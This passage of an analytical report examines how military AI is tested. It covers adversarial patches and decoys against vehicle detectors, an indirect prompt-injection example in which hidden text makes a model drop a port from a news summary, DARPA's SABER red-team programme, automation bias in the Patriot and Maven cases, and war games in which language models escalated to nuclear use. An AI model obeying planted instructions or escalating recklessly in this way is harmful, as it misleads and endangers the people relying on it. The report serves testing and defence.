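The defence does not work for Maven in Somalia or Ukraine, where finding the problems was the testers' job but fell to users during wartime operations. Analysts could switch the software off or check its answers, which limited the harm.

The drone boats are a mixed case. The collision damaged equipment in a trial, where such a fault should appear. The towing accident could have killed someone, which means the testers had skipped an earlier, safer test. Either accident counts as a success for testing only if engineers also find the cause, correct it and repeat the failed test. They may have done so, but the Navy has not published the results. By March 2026 it was sending GARCs on wartime patrols while another GARC was failing a test in the same region.

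## How are deliberate attacks on a system in use tested?

An enemy can make a model fail without having access to it before delivery. Planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, requires tampering with the model or its training data, but hiding a truck from a finished detector may take only some netting or a printed sheet. Armies look for such weaknesses with a red team, testers who act as the enemy and try to make the system fail.

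### What an attacker can change

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability denies users timely service, for example by feeding a drone's processor images that slow it down until the boxes around vehicles appear too late. An attack on integrity makes the system give answers that suit the attacker, such as drawing no box around a truck. An attack on privacy extracts information about the model or its training data, and could reveal to an enemy which of its vehicles the army has photographed.

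Most attacks on the integrity of a system in use are evasion attacks, which change the model's input so that it gives a wrong output. To create these attacks in the laboratory, researchers often reverse the training method. They keep the model's parameters fixed and adjust the image to increase the error, often so slightly that a person sees no difference.

Soldiers usually can't edit the pixels in an enemy drone's video, so they have to change the scene its camera films. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition, and black and white stickers that made a model misread road signs. Object detectors are harder to fool, because a pattern has to work at several scales and keep working as distance, angle and light change. A decoy makes a detector report a vehicle where there is none, so a test that counts only the vehicles the detector misses won't record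 that error.

An enemy can also interfere with the sensors, for instance by dazzling a camera or sending false signals to a navigation receiver. Vassilev and colleagues report that combining several kinds of data, such as data from different types of sensor, does not by itself seem to make a model more robust, and that an attack on one kind can be enough to fool it. They also warn that compressing a model to fit a small computer can make it easier to fool. A red team should therefore attack the compressed version that runs on the drone, even if another team has already attacked the original.

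Language models have a different weakness because they receive their instructions and the material they work on through the same channel. A model may therefore follow a sentence in a document that it should only summarise. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will later read. Suppose a staff officer asks for a summary of 200 foreign news reports, and one of them contains invisible text telling the model to leave out a certain port. The summary may still read well, so the officer would have no reason to suspect it.

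Researchers have used instructions planted in outside text to make models suppress sources, waste time on background tasks and forward private data to an attacker. AI agents are more exposed because they can act on what they read. A red team can test for this by planting instructions in the material a model reads, then recording separately whether the model did the officer's task and whether it did the planted one. In March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues judged that no existing defence gave full protection. They suggested designing systems on the assumption that some of these attacks will succeed, for example by giving fewer permissions to the model that reads outside text.

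### Setting up a red-team test

Before a test, the organizers decide how much the red team may know about the model. In a white-box test, the team has full knowledge of it, including its parameters and training data. In a gray-box test, the team has partial knowledge. In a black-box test, the team knows little or nothing about how the model works but can usually submit inputs and see the outputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries to fool an image classifier. Attackers who cannot query the model can train a substitute, design an attack against it, and hope the attack also works on the real target.

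Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box tests, in which the attacker has the model's parameters, as a way to measure a system against the worst case. An enemy will rarely have the parameters, but the test is more realistic for a drone than for a model on a guarded server, because drones crash in enemy territory and somebody may recover the computer.

The organisers also have to decide which attacks the red team may use. In a test of a vehicle detector, the team might be allowed to cover trucks and put out decoys but not to break into the radio link. Restricting the attacks makes the result easier to interpret, but the army then learns nothing about attacks through the radio.

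Testers also need to define a successful attack. In the vehicle example, an attack might succeed if the detector fails to draw a box around a truck for at least one second while it is in view. Testers should fly each pass with and without the attack, and count a success only if the detector finds the truck when the attack is absent. They should also fly a pass with a plain sheet of the same size. If the plain sheet hides the truck as well as the designed pattern does, the detector is failing because of the sheet rather than the pattern, and an enemy could exploit that without a specialist in machine learning.

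### Attackers who adapt

Many published defences have worked only against attackers who did not know about them. Vassilev and colleagues describe one team that got round 13 defences by designing attacks against each, and another that bypassed 10 methods for detecting manipulated inputs. A red team therefore needs to know how the defence works and have time to design attacks against it. Rerunning a library of old attacks helps find known faults, but it favours defences built to stop those attacks.

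The invented numbers below show why this matters. Testers run three versions of the vehicle detector on 100 trucks in ordinary conditions, then on the same trucks covered with patterns from an existing library, and finally with patterns designed against that version:

| Trucks found out of 100 | No attack | Library patterns | Adapted patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard detector** | 92 | 40 | 8 |
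| **Standard detector with a pattern filter** | 90 | 84 | 12 |
| **Detector trained on attacks** | 84 | 70 | 55 |

The filter seems an excellent defence until the red team designs patterns that pass through it. The third detector has had adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated images with correct labels to the training data. Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have held up fairly well, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images and requires more computation.

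If the enemy covers 5 percent of its trucks with adapted patterns, the standard detector finds about 88 percent of all trucks and the adversarially trained one about 83 percent. The standard detector finds more trucks overall until the enemy covers about 15 percent of them. But the enemy chooses which trucks to cover and will probably start with the ones carrying missiles. An army that cares mostly about those trucks may prefer the adversarially trained detector even if it finds fewer trucks overall.

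### From GARD to SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, first worked on defences. In 2019 it announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). GARD researchers publicly released tools including Armory, a platform for testing defences against attacks, and APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real settings.

DARPA's SABER programme, announced in March 2025, tests attacks on AI systems in the field. Its solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (DARPA, 2025), argues that earlier researchers mostly assumed direct control of a model's inputs and full access to its parameters. Their results therefore give an upper bound on what an enemy could do, and nobody knows how close a real attack would come to it. Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, told bidders in a document with the same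 title that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". That could mean the attacks don't work there, or that nobody has tried hard enough in public.

Research contractors build the attack tools, a government team uses them, and existing military programmes lend the systems under attack. The plan has two exercises:

| | Ground exercise | Drone exercise |
|---|---|---|
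| **System** | Driverless vehicle crossing terrain to a goal | Rotary-wing drone on reconnaissance or strike missions |
| **Likely sensors** | Cameras, thermal imaging, satellite navigation, lidar (laser ranging), radar | Cameras and possibly thermal imaging |
| **Red team's aim** | Reduce average speed | Reduce the share of missions completed |
| **Programme months** | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

The first four months are for preparation and the last two for writing up. Each exercise consists of four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, to establish a baseline. Its members receive no passwords, parameters or ready-made backdoors in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for bidders, adds that the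 experiments will compare levels of access from white-box to "hidden-box" and examine how much an attack's stealth matters.

The red team can attack the whole chain that produces and runs the model, including the surroundings, the sensors, the stored training data and the link to the vehicle. Bastian told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that "there are more areas of vulnerability than just the model". But every attack has to work through the AI, so the team may break into a vehicle's computer to alter its model but may not take direct control of the steering. The team also doesn't test language models or build defences, although it will share what it learns with the systems' owners.

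DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

R = 1 / (θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to between 0 and 1, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team. DARPA wants R to rise 10 percent above the baseline by the third month of each exercise, 20 percent by the sixth and 40 percent by the ninth.

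Suppose the weights are equal, and in the baseline experiment the vehicle keeps 80 percent of its speed, with T at 0.6 and C at 0.7. The average of the three is 0.7, so R is 1.43. To raise R by 40 percent, the red team must bring the average down to 0.5. It could cut the vehicle to 20 percent of its normal speed while leaving T and C unchanged, or leave the vehicle at 80 percent and reduce T to 0.3 and C to 0.4. Both count as the same improvement, but a commander would worry much more about the first. DARPA says it wants the measure to show such trade-offs, which requires reporting P, T and C separately.

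The score may also rise because of practice rather than the new tools, since by the ninth month the red team will have had three earlier chances to study much the same system. SABER's hypothesis is that a team with advanced tools assesses systems better than a team without them. The published plan does not include a second team with equal practice but only the old tools, which would test this more directly.

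DARPA expected to start in November 2025 but seems to have made its first awards later. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems on 1 February 2026, and HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* lists one worth up to $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin that month. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the 24 months began in February, the ground exercise started around June 2026, and three of its four experiments have probably taken place.

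No results appear to be public. The programme operates at the Secret level, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything, so the lack of published results is not evidence that the attacks failed. DARPA wants the operational test office, among other bodies, to take over the methods, so the results could affect how the Pentagon tests AI even if outsiders never see them.

### The crowdsourced medical exercise

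The Pentagon has also tried red-teaming with people who are not attack specialists. In the autumn of 2024, more than 200 clinicians and health-care analysts looked for faults in three popular language models, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran the exercise for CDAO. Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) reported that the participants examined two uses, summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical adviser, and produced more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases.

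Clinicians are a sensible choice for this work because they can recognise a plausible summary that omits a dangerous allergy. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that the programme was meant to bring in "a wide variety of perspectives and disciplines". The total of 800 findings is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each of 200 participants had made 20 attempts, it would mean a problem in one attempt out of five, but with 200 attempts each it would be one in 50. Several people may also have reported the same fault, and a bias that appears in ordinary use is not evidence that an enemy could exploit the model. The findings are most useful as a list of cases to investigate and to run again on later models.

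### What is public about testing AI survivability

The operational test office's AI manual already treats attacks on models as part of survivability. In its *2025 Annual Report*, the office calls for sustained investment in test facilities that can imitate enemy systems enabled by AI and other new technologies. Such facilities would help testers see how an American ship performs against an AI-guided missile, but not necessarily whether an enemy can fool the ship's own AI. Finding that out takes people who know how to attack models.

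### Would an enemy bother with sophisticated attacks?

An army with netting, smoke and wooden decoys may have little need for optimised patterns. Evidence about attackers outside the laboratory partly supports this view. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had manipulated to evade it, using simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. A man in New Jersey later used wigs to get past its face recognition, according to federal prosecutors.

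The phishing study covered pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed an attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. A state preparing for war also has different resources from criminals after quick money, and can pay specialists to work on one model for years. If thousands of drones carry the same model, a pattern that defeats one may defeat them all, and printing more copies of the pattern is cheap.

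The effect of an attack depends largely on whether a person also checks the image. Netting can hide a truck from both the model and a soldier. A pattern designed only to fool the model leaves the truck visible, so an alert soldier may still spot it, but a drone that attacks without human review lacks this safeguard. Retraining the model also gives some protection, because a pattern designed against one version may not work on the next.

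It makes sense to test cheap deception first, since any enemy can use it, and then measure how much a sophisticated attack adds. SABER will help with the second step because it measures cost and time as well as damage. It will not show whether an enemy would rather jam a drone's radio or shoot it down than attack its AI, because the programme excludes attacks that bypass the AI.

### When the red team finds nothing

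If every attack fails, the army has learned that this red team, with its particular access, equipment and time, could not defeat this version of the system. The army could estimate a failure rate from 299 flights without a failure, but not from this result, because the calculation assumes that the trials resemble later uses. Even if 300 patterns fail, another may succeed every time, and an enemy will look for that one and use it repeatedly.

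A test that finds no successful attack still has some value. Vassilev and colleagues argue that adversarial testing can close off many routes of attack and make the remaining ones too difficult for some attackers. They also cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Testing can make that prompt harder to find, but the army also has to limit the damage if an enemy finds it.

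Failure to break a system is stronger evidence that it is secure when the testers had more time and more access. Three months of failed attacks by a white-box team, which can inspect the system's internals, is much better evidence than a week of failed attacks by a black-box team. A successful attack is easier to interpret. If testers can repeat it, they have proved that the weakness exists, though not that an enemy will find it or can use it in bad weather.

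The army can also test the red team. It could add a copy of the detector with a known weakness, such as missing trucks that carry a certain pattern of stripes, to the systems being tested without telling the red team. If the red team misses that weakness, its failure to find one in the real detector is not very reassuring.

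## What goes wrong when people rely on the system?

Many plans for military AI depend on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. For example, an analyst checks the boxes that the launcher detector draws on an image, or an officer approves each target that a planning tool proposes. How well this works depends on how often the person notices an error, and people can trust a machine too much or too little.

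Over-reliance, or automation bias, takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for example by reporting a civilian truck as a launcher because the detector labelled it as one. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. An analyst who stops searching images in which the detector has drawn no boxes will miss the targets it missed.

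Under-reliance, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's output when it should be believed. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the case as a reminder that distrusting a machine can do as much harm as trusting it. Simply telling operators to be more sceptical may therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

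### How many errors a reviewer removes

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 percent of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of the 100 errors let 10 through, and reviewers who catch half let 50 through. Reviewers will also reject some correct recommendations, and if they reject 5 percent of the 900, the army loses 45 valid targets.

A second reviewer who also catches half the errors would reduce the 50 to 25, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If both check the recommendation against the same outdated map, both will miss every error that comes from the map. Reviewers are most useful when they have a separate source of information and enough time to consult it.

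Making a machine more accurate can also make its reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose engineers cut a machine's error rate from 10 percent to 2 percent, and the reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, catch only 40 percent of them instead of 90 percent. In 1,000 cases, the machine makes 20 errors instead of 100, but the reviewers miss 12 instead of 10.

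### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot's software classified radar tracks using hand-written rules rather than a learned model, but its crews, like people who review an AI system's output, had to decide quickly whether to believe a label on a screen.

On 23 March a battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning from a mission. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that label were too broad, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft didn't answer the battery's electronic identification query, probably because its own equipment had lost power. Some of the battery's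 communications equipment had also not yet arrived, which limited the crew's picture of the wider airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.

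Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. American investigators found that the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. In 2005 a Defense Science Board task force described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. This approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 Patriots had only nine ballistic missiles to engage, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With that many friendly flights, the system was likely to misclassify a friendly aircraft eventually, even if such errors were rare.

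*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because crews defaulted to automatic settings. Automation bias only partly explains the Tornado shootdown. The crew had also received no reply to the identification query, which seemed to confirm the software's label. A more sceptical crew with the same information and the same minute to decide might also have fired.

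### Experiments on reliance

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, respond to advice when identifying aircraft. After five practice rounds, each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

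People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. These figures measure how often people switched, not how often they were wrong, and switching after correct advice is a good use of the AI. They are therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who is misled by it.

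Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the visible features were enough to find the right answer. Across all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9.0 percent. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

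Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the civilians in 45.1 percent. They conclude that under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance, but this is doubtful. The AI was right in only about half the trials, so a figure of 44 percent of all trials would mean that the cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions. The count apparently includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The cadets got 77 percent of their practice rounds right, so most of them probably had nothing to change.

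The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, although its cause is uncertain. The civilians got only 52 percent of their practice rounds right, about as good as guessing, which may have made them more willing to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, but the two surveys were three years apart, and cadets are students rather than experienced officers. Encouragingly, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. Soldiers who pay attention to such descriptions need accurate ones, since an inadequate test could lead them to trust a poor system.

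Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In a 2025 experiment, also with US military participants, Paul Lushenko studied their trust in AI rather than how often they acted on its mistakes.

Both aircraft experiments may understate over-reliance in the field. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow box first and has no earlier judgement to defend. The advice was also wrong half the time, and users of a fielded system that was usually right would have more reason to stop checking it.

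Among the civilian studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing their usual work showed much weaker bias or none. An army therefore has to measure automation bias in its own operators rather than rely on a published rate.

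### Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign

The largest known use of AI in targeting began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Maven Smart System helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*), or about 340 a day. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

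These figures count targets struck, and it is unclear how many of them AI proposed. The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, according to The Decoder. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the Post for a figure of roughly 1,000 targets generated and prioritised in the first day. Military planners also build databases of possible targets before a war, so people had probably already chosen many of the first day's targets.

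Accounts of the language model's role differ too. Maven has included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an interface that helps connect Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets directly. An anonymous official told Katrina Manson, for her book on Maven, that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. No comparable public figure exists for their effect on errors.

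Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, and officials maintain that commanders decided on every strike. The public record does not show how many people reviewed the targets, how long they spent on each, how many they rejected or whether they looked at the original images. The Pentagon and Palantir, the company that builds the system, declined to comment on its performance. In exercises before the war, an Army corps used Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people. If 20 people were on duty around the clock and received 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's time, including the time to choose a weapon. The staff for Iran was probably larger, but without the real numbers, outsiders cannot estimate how many errors the reviewers caught.

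### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Published death tolls range from 157 to at least 175. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes the lower figure to a UN mission. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

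The site of the Minab school had once been part of an Iranian military compound and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Chennamkulath (2026) reports in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that some American analysts noticed the change, but the information never reached the main targeting database. Intelligence officers are supposed to check outdated target records against other imagery before a strike, but they apparently did not do so sufficiently, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law.

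Reports conflict about AI's part in the strike. In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. In September officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's inquiry had identified compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the failures. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October.

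Defense One infers that Maven let targeting move faster than people could check it. That is plausible, but a slower process might have picked the same building from the same database. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. If the reviewers saw only the old record, they had no contrary evidence to ignore, and the main failure was the outdated data. If newer images were available and nobody opened them because Maven had already listed the site, it would be fair to call the failure automation bias. The published accounts do not establish which happened.

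Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it can't correct the official databases. The flags should help with outdated records, but they could also lead to errors of omission, because a hurried reviewer may take the absence of a flag as proof that a site is military.

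### Testing people and machine together

Browne and Bailey argue that a system that works well in isolation but confuses its operators has not earned confidence. To find out whether it does, testers should give comparable cases to people alone, to the machine alone and to both together. In this invented test, there are 400 possible targets, of which 360 are military and 40 are civilian:

| Who decides | Time per case | Military targets approved (of 360) | Civilian sites approved (of 40) |
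|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine alone** | Seconds | 340 | 16 |
| **People alone** | 20 minutes | 300 | 6 |
| **People with machine** | 20 minutes | 345 | 4 |
| **People alone** | 2 minutes | 250 | 15 |
| **People with machine** | 2 minutes | 338 | 14 |

With 20 minutes per case, reviewers working with the machine do better than either does alone. With two minutes, they approve nearly as many civilian sites as the machine does by itself, a change that a test at only one pace would miss. Whether the machine helps at the faster pace depends on why the reviewers have only two minutes. If the enemy's attack forces that pace, the reviewers are better off with the machine than without it. If commanders shortened the review because the machine made a faster pace possible, the number of civilian sites approved has risen from 6 to 14.

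Testers have to plant errors because natural ones may be too rare or too hard to verify. Some should be visible in the image, such as a bus labelled as a launcher. Others should require a second source to detect, as when an old database record conflicts with a recent photograph. Testers should also include targets for which the machine raises no alert, because the aircraft experiments could not measure errors of omission. They should include correct but surprising recommendations as well, to measure under-reliance.

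Planted errors must be about as rare as errors in real use, or the reviewers will become unusually watchful, so the test has to be long. To show with 95 percent confidence that a team catches at least 95 percent of one kind of error, testers must plant 59 errors and the team must catch them all. At an error rate of 2 percent, the team has to review 2,950 recommendations. Testers also need many different reviewers, because one person's misses are likely to resemble each other. Supervising an AI agent is even more demanding, because the supervisor has to check a whole chain of steps.

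Some participants should record their own judgement before they see the machine's output, so that testers can measure how often the output changes their minds. Others should see the output first, as they would at work. Time limits, interruptions and shift lengths should match the expected operation, and testers should compare results from the first hour of a shift with those from the last.

Testers can measure workload by combining a questionnaire with a second task, such as answering radio messages, and counting the messages that go unanswered. They can measure trust by asking operators how often they expect the machine to be right and comparing the answers with its actual accuracy. But a crew that accepts 95 percent of correct recommendations and 90 percent of wrong ones is barely reviewing them, even if its members report otherwise on a questionnaire.

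### Compared with what?

Supporters of these systems can reply that people make terrible mistakes without them. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. In figures that Air Force Times repeats, even the soldiers who outscored Maven at recognising objects were wrong about one time in six.

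This is a good argument against comparing AI with a perfect analyst. Testers should instead compare it with what the armed forces would do without it, given the staff, data and time they actually have, and they need to measure that before the old practice disappears. The number of people available to review targets can also change. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm has shrunk from ten people to one. Tests with a full team of specialists would provide little evidence about a headquarters that has only one.

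Historical comparisons are harder to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after AI was introduced, but this does not prove that AI was the cause, since the number and kind of strikes can change at the same time.

The comparison should cover the number of mistakes as well as the rate. Suppose planners without AI strike 100 targets a day and 2 percent are mistakes. A system that halves the error rate but lets them strike 1,000 targets a day raises mistaken strikes from two to ten a day. Commanders may decide that the other 990 strikes justify those ten, but they can't make that judgement from an error rate alone.

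## How do language models and AI agents fail, and can they be tested?

Language models are harder to test than a detector that only identifies launchers, because they can write anything from a fuel estimate to a plan for a blockade, and testers have no correct answers to compare much of this output against. AI agents also act on what they write, for example by querying a database or handing part of a job to another agent. Most of the public evidence on how these systems fail comes from universities and think tanks.

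### Early war games with language models

Several research teams have put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran a fictional nation for 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Each model was run ten times from each of three starting points (a neutral world, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 simulations.

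The researchers scored de-escalation as −2, keeping the status quo as 0, posturing as 4, non-violent escalation as 12, violence as 28 and nuclear use as 60. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation afterwards. In the neutral world, GPT-3.5's average score per nation rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 there, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear attack about 7 percent of the time, and its output once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

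The average score is hard to interpret because 15 acts of posturing add as much to it as one nuclear attack. The separate counts of violent and nuclear actions are more useful for deciding whether to trust a model.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with human players. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played through a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game, with 80 games for each configuration. The newer models resembled the experts less. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

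The expert teams were often aggressive too. Those that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second 94 percent of the time, and those that started with de-escalation turned aggressive 65 percent of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 100 and 86 percent.

The models sometimes reacted oddly to instructions. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing added that the president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to any model, which is a serious problem for a staff that wants a model to play a particular enemy commander in an exercise.

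### Payne's nuclear crises

All of those models are now obsolete. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

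Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulates accidents by randomly replacing some nuclear-level actions with more severe ones. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, both already severe, and the program raised them to all-out war.

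Payne's most useful finding for testers is that GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with deadlines. Its typical peak on the escalation scale, where 450 means tactical nuclear use and 1,000 means all-out war, was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another, so safety tests should vary the time pressure. The advice is sound even though the numbers are small. If deadlines made no difference, a win-loss split this lopsided would still occur about 6 percent of the time. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have changed the model's behaviour.

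The game's rules probably explain part of the aggression. On each turn, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the gap in severity, and a large enough lead wins the game. A concession therefore tends to lose territory, and models that never conceded may simply have been playing to win. Some of the instructions also encouraged aggression. In one scenario, the rising power's instructions said that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage.

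### What a simulated crisis shows about real use

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They reran the neutral scenario from the game by Rivera and colleagues ten times for each setting, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think privately about ways to de-escalate cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, cut the score by up to 48 percent. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 percent.

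Elbaum and Panter's results are good evidence that the 2024 scores are not a fixed property of language models, but weaker evidence that the models are safe. Nuclear attacks fell to zero in the ten games with the de-escalation prompt, but so small a sample is still compatible with an attack in up to 26 percent of games. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every threat would have scored very well.

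If 50 words in a prompt can halve a model's escalation, a different 50 can presumably increase it, and two staff officers who write their own prompts may get opposite advice without knowing why. The assigned role also matters. In a study summarised by Elbaum and Panter, Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 scenarios and found them most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

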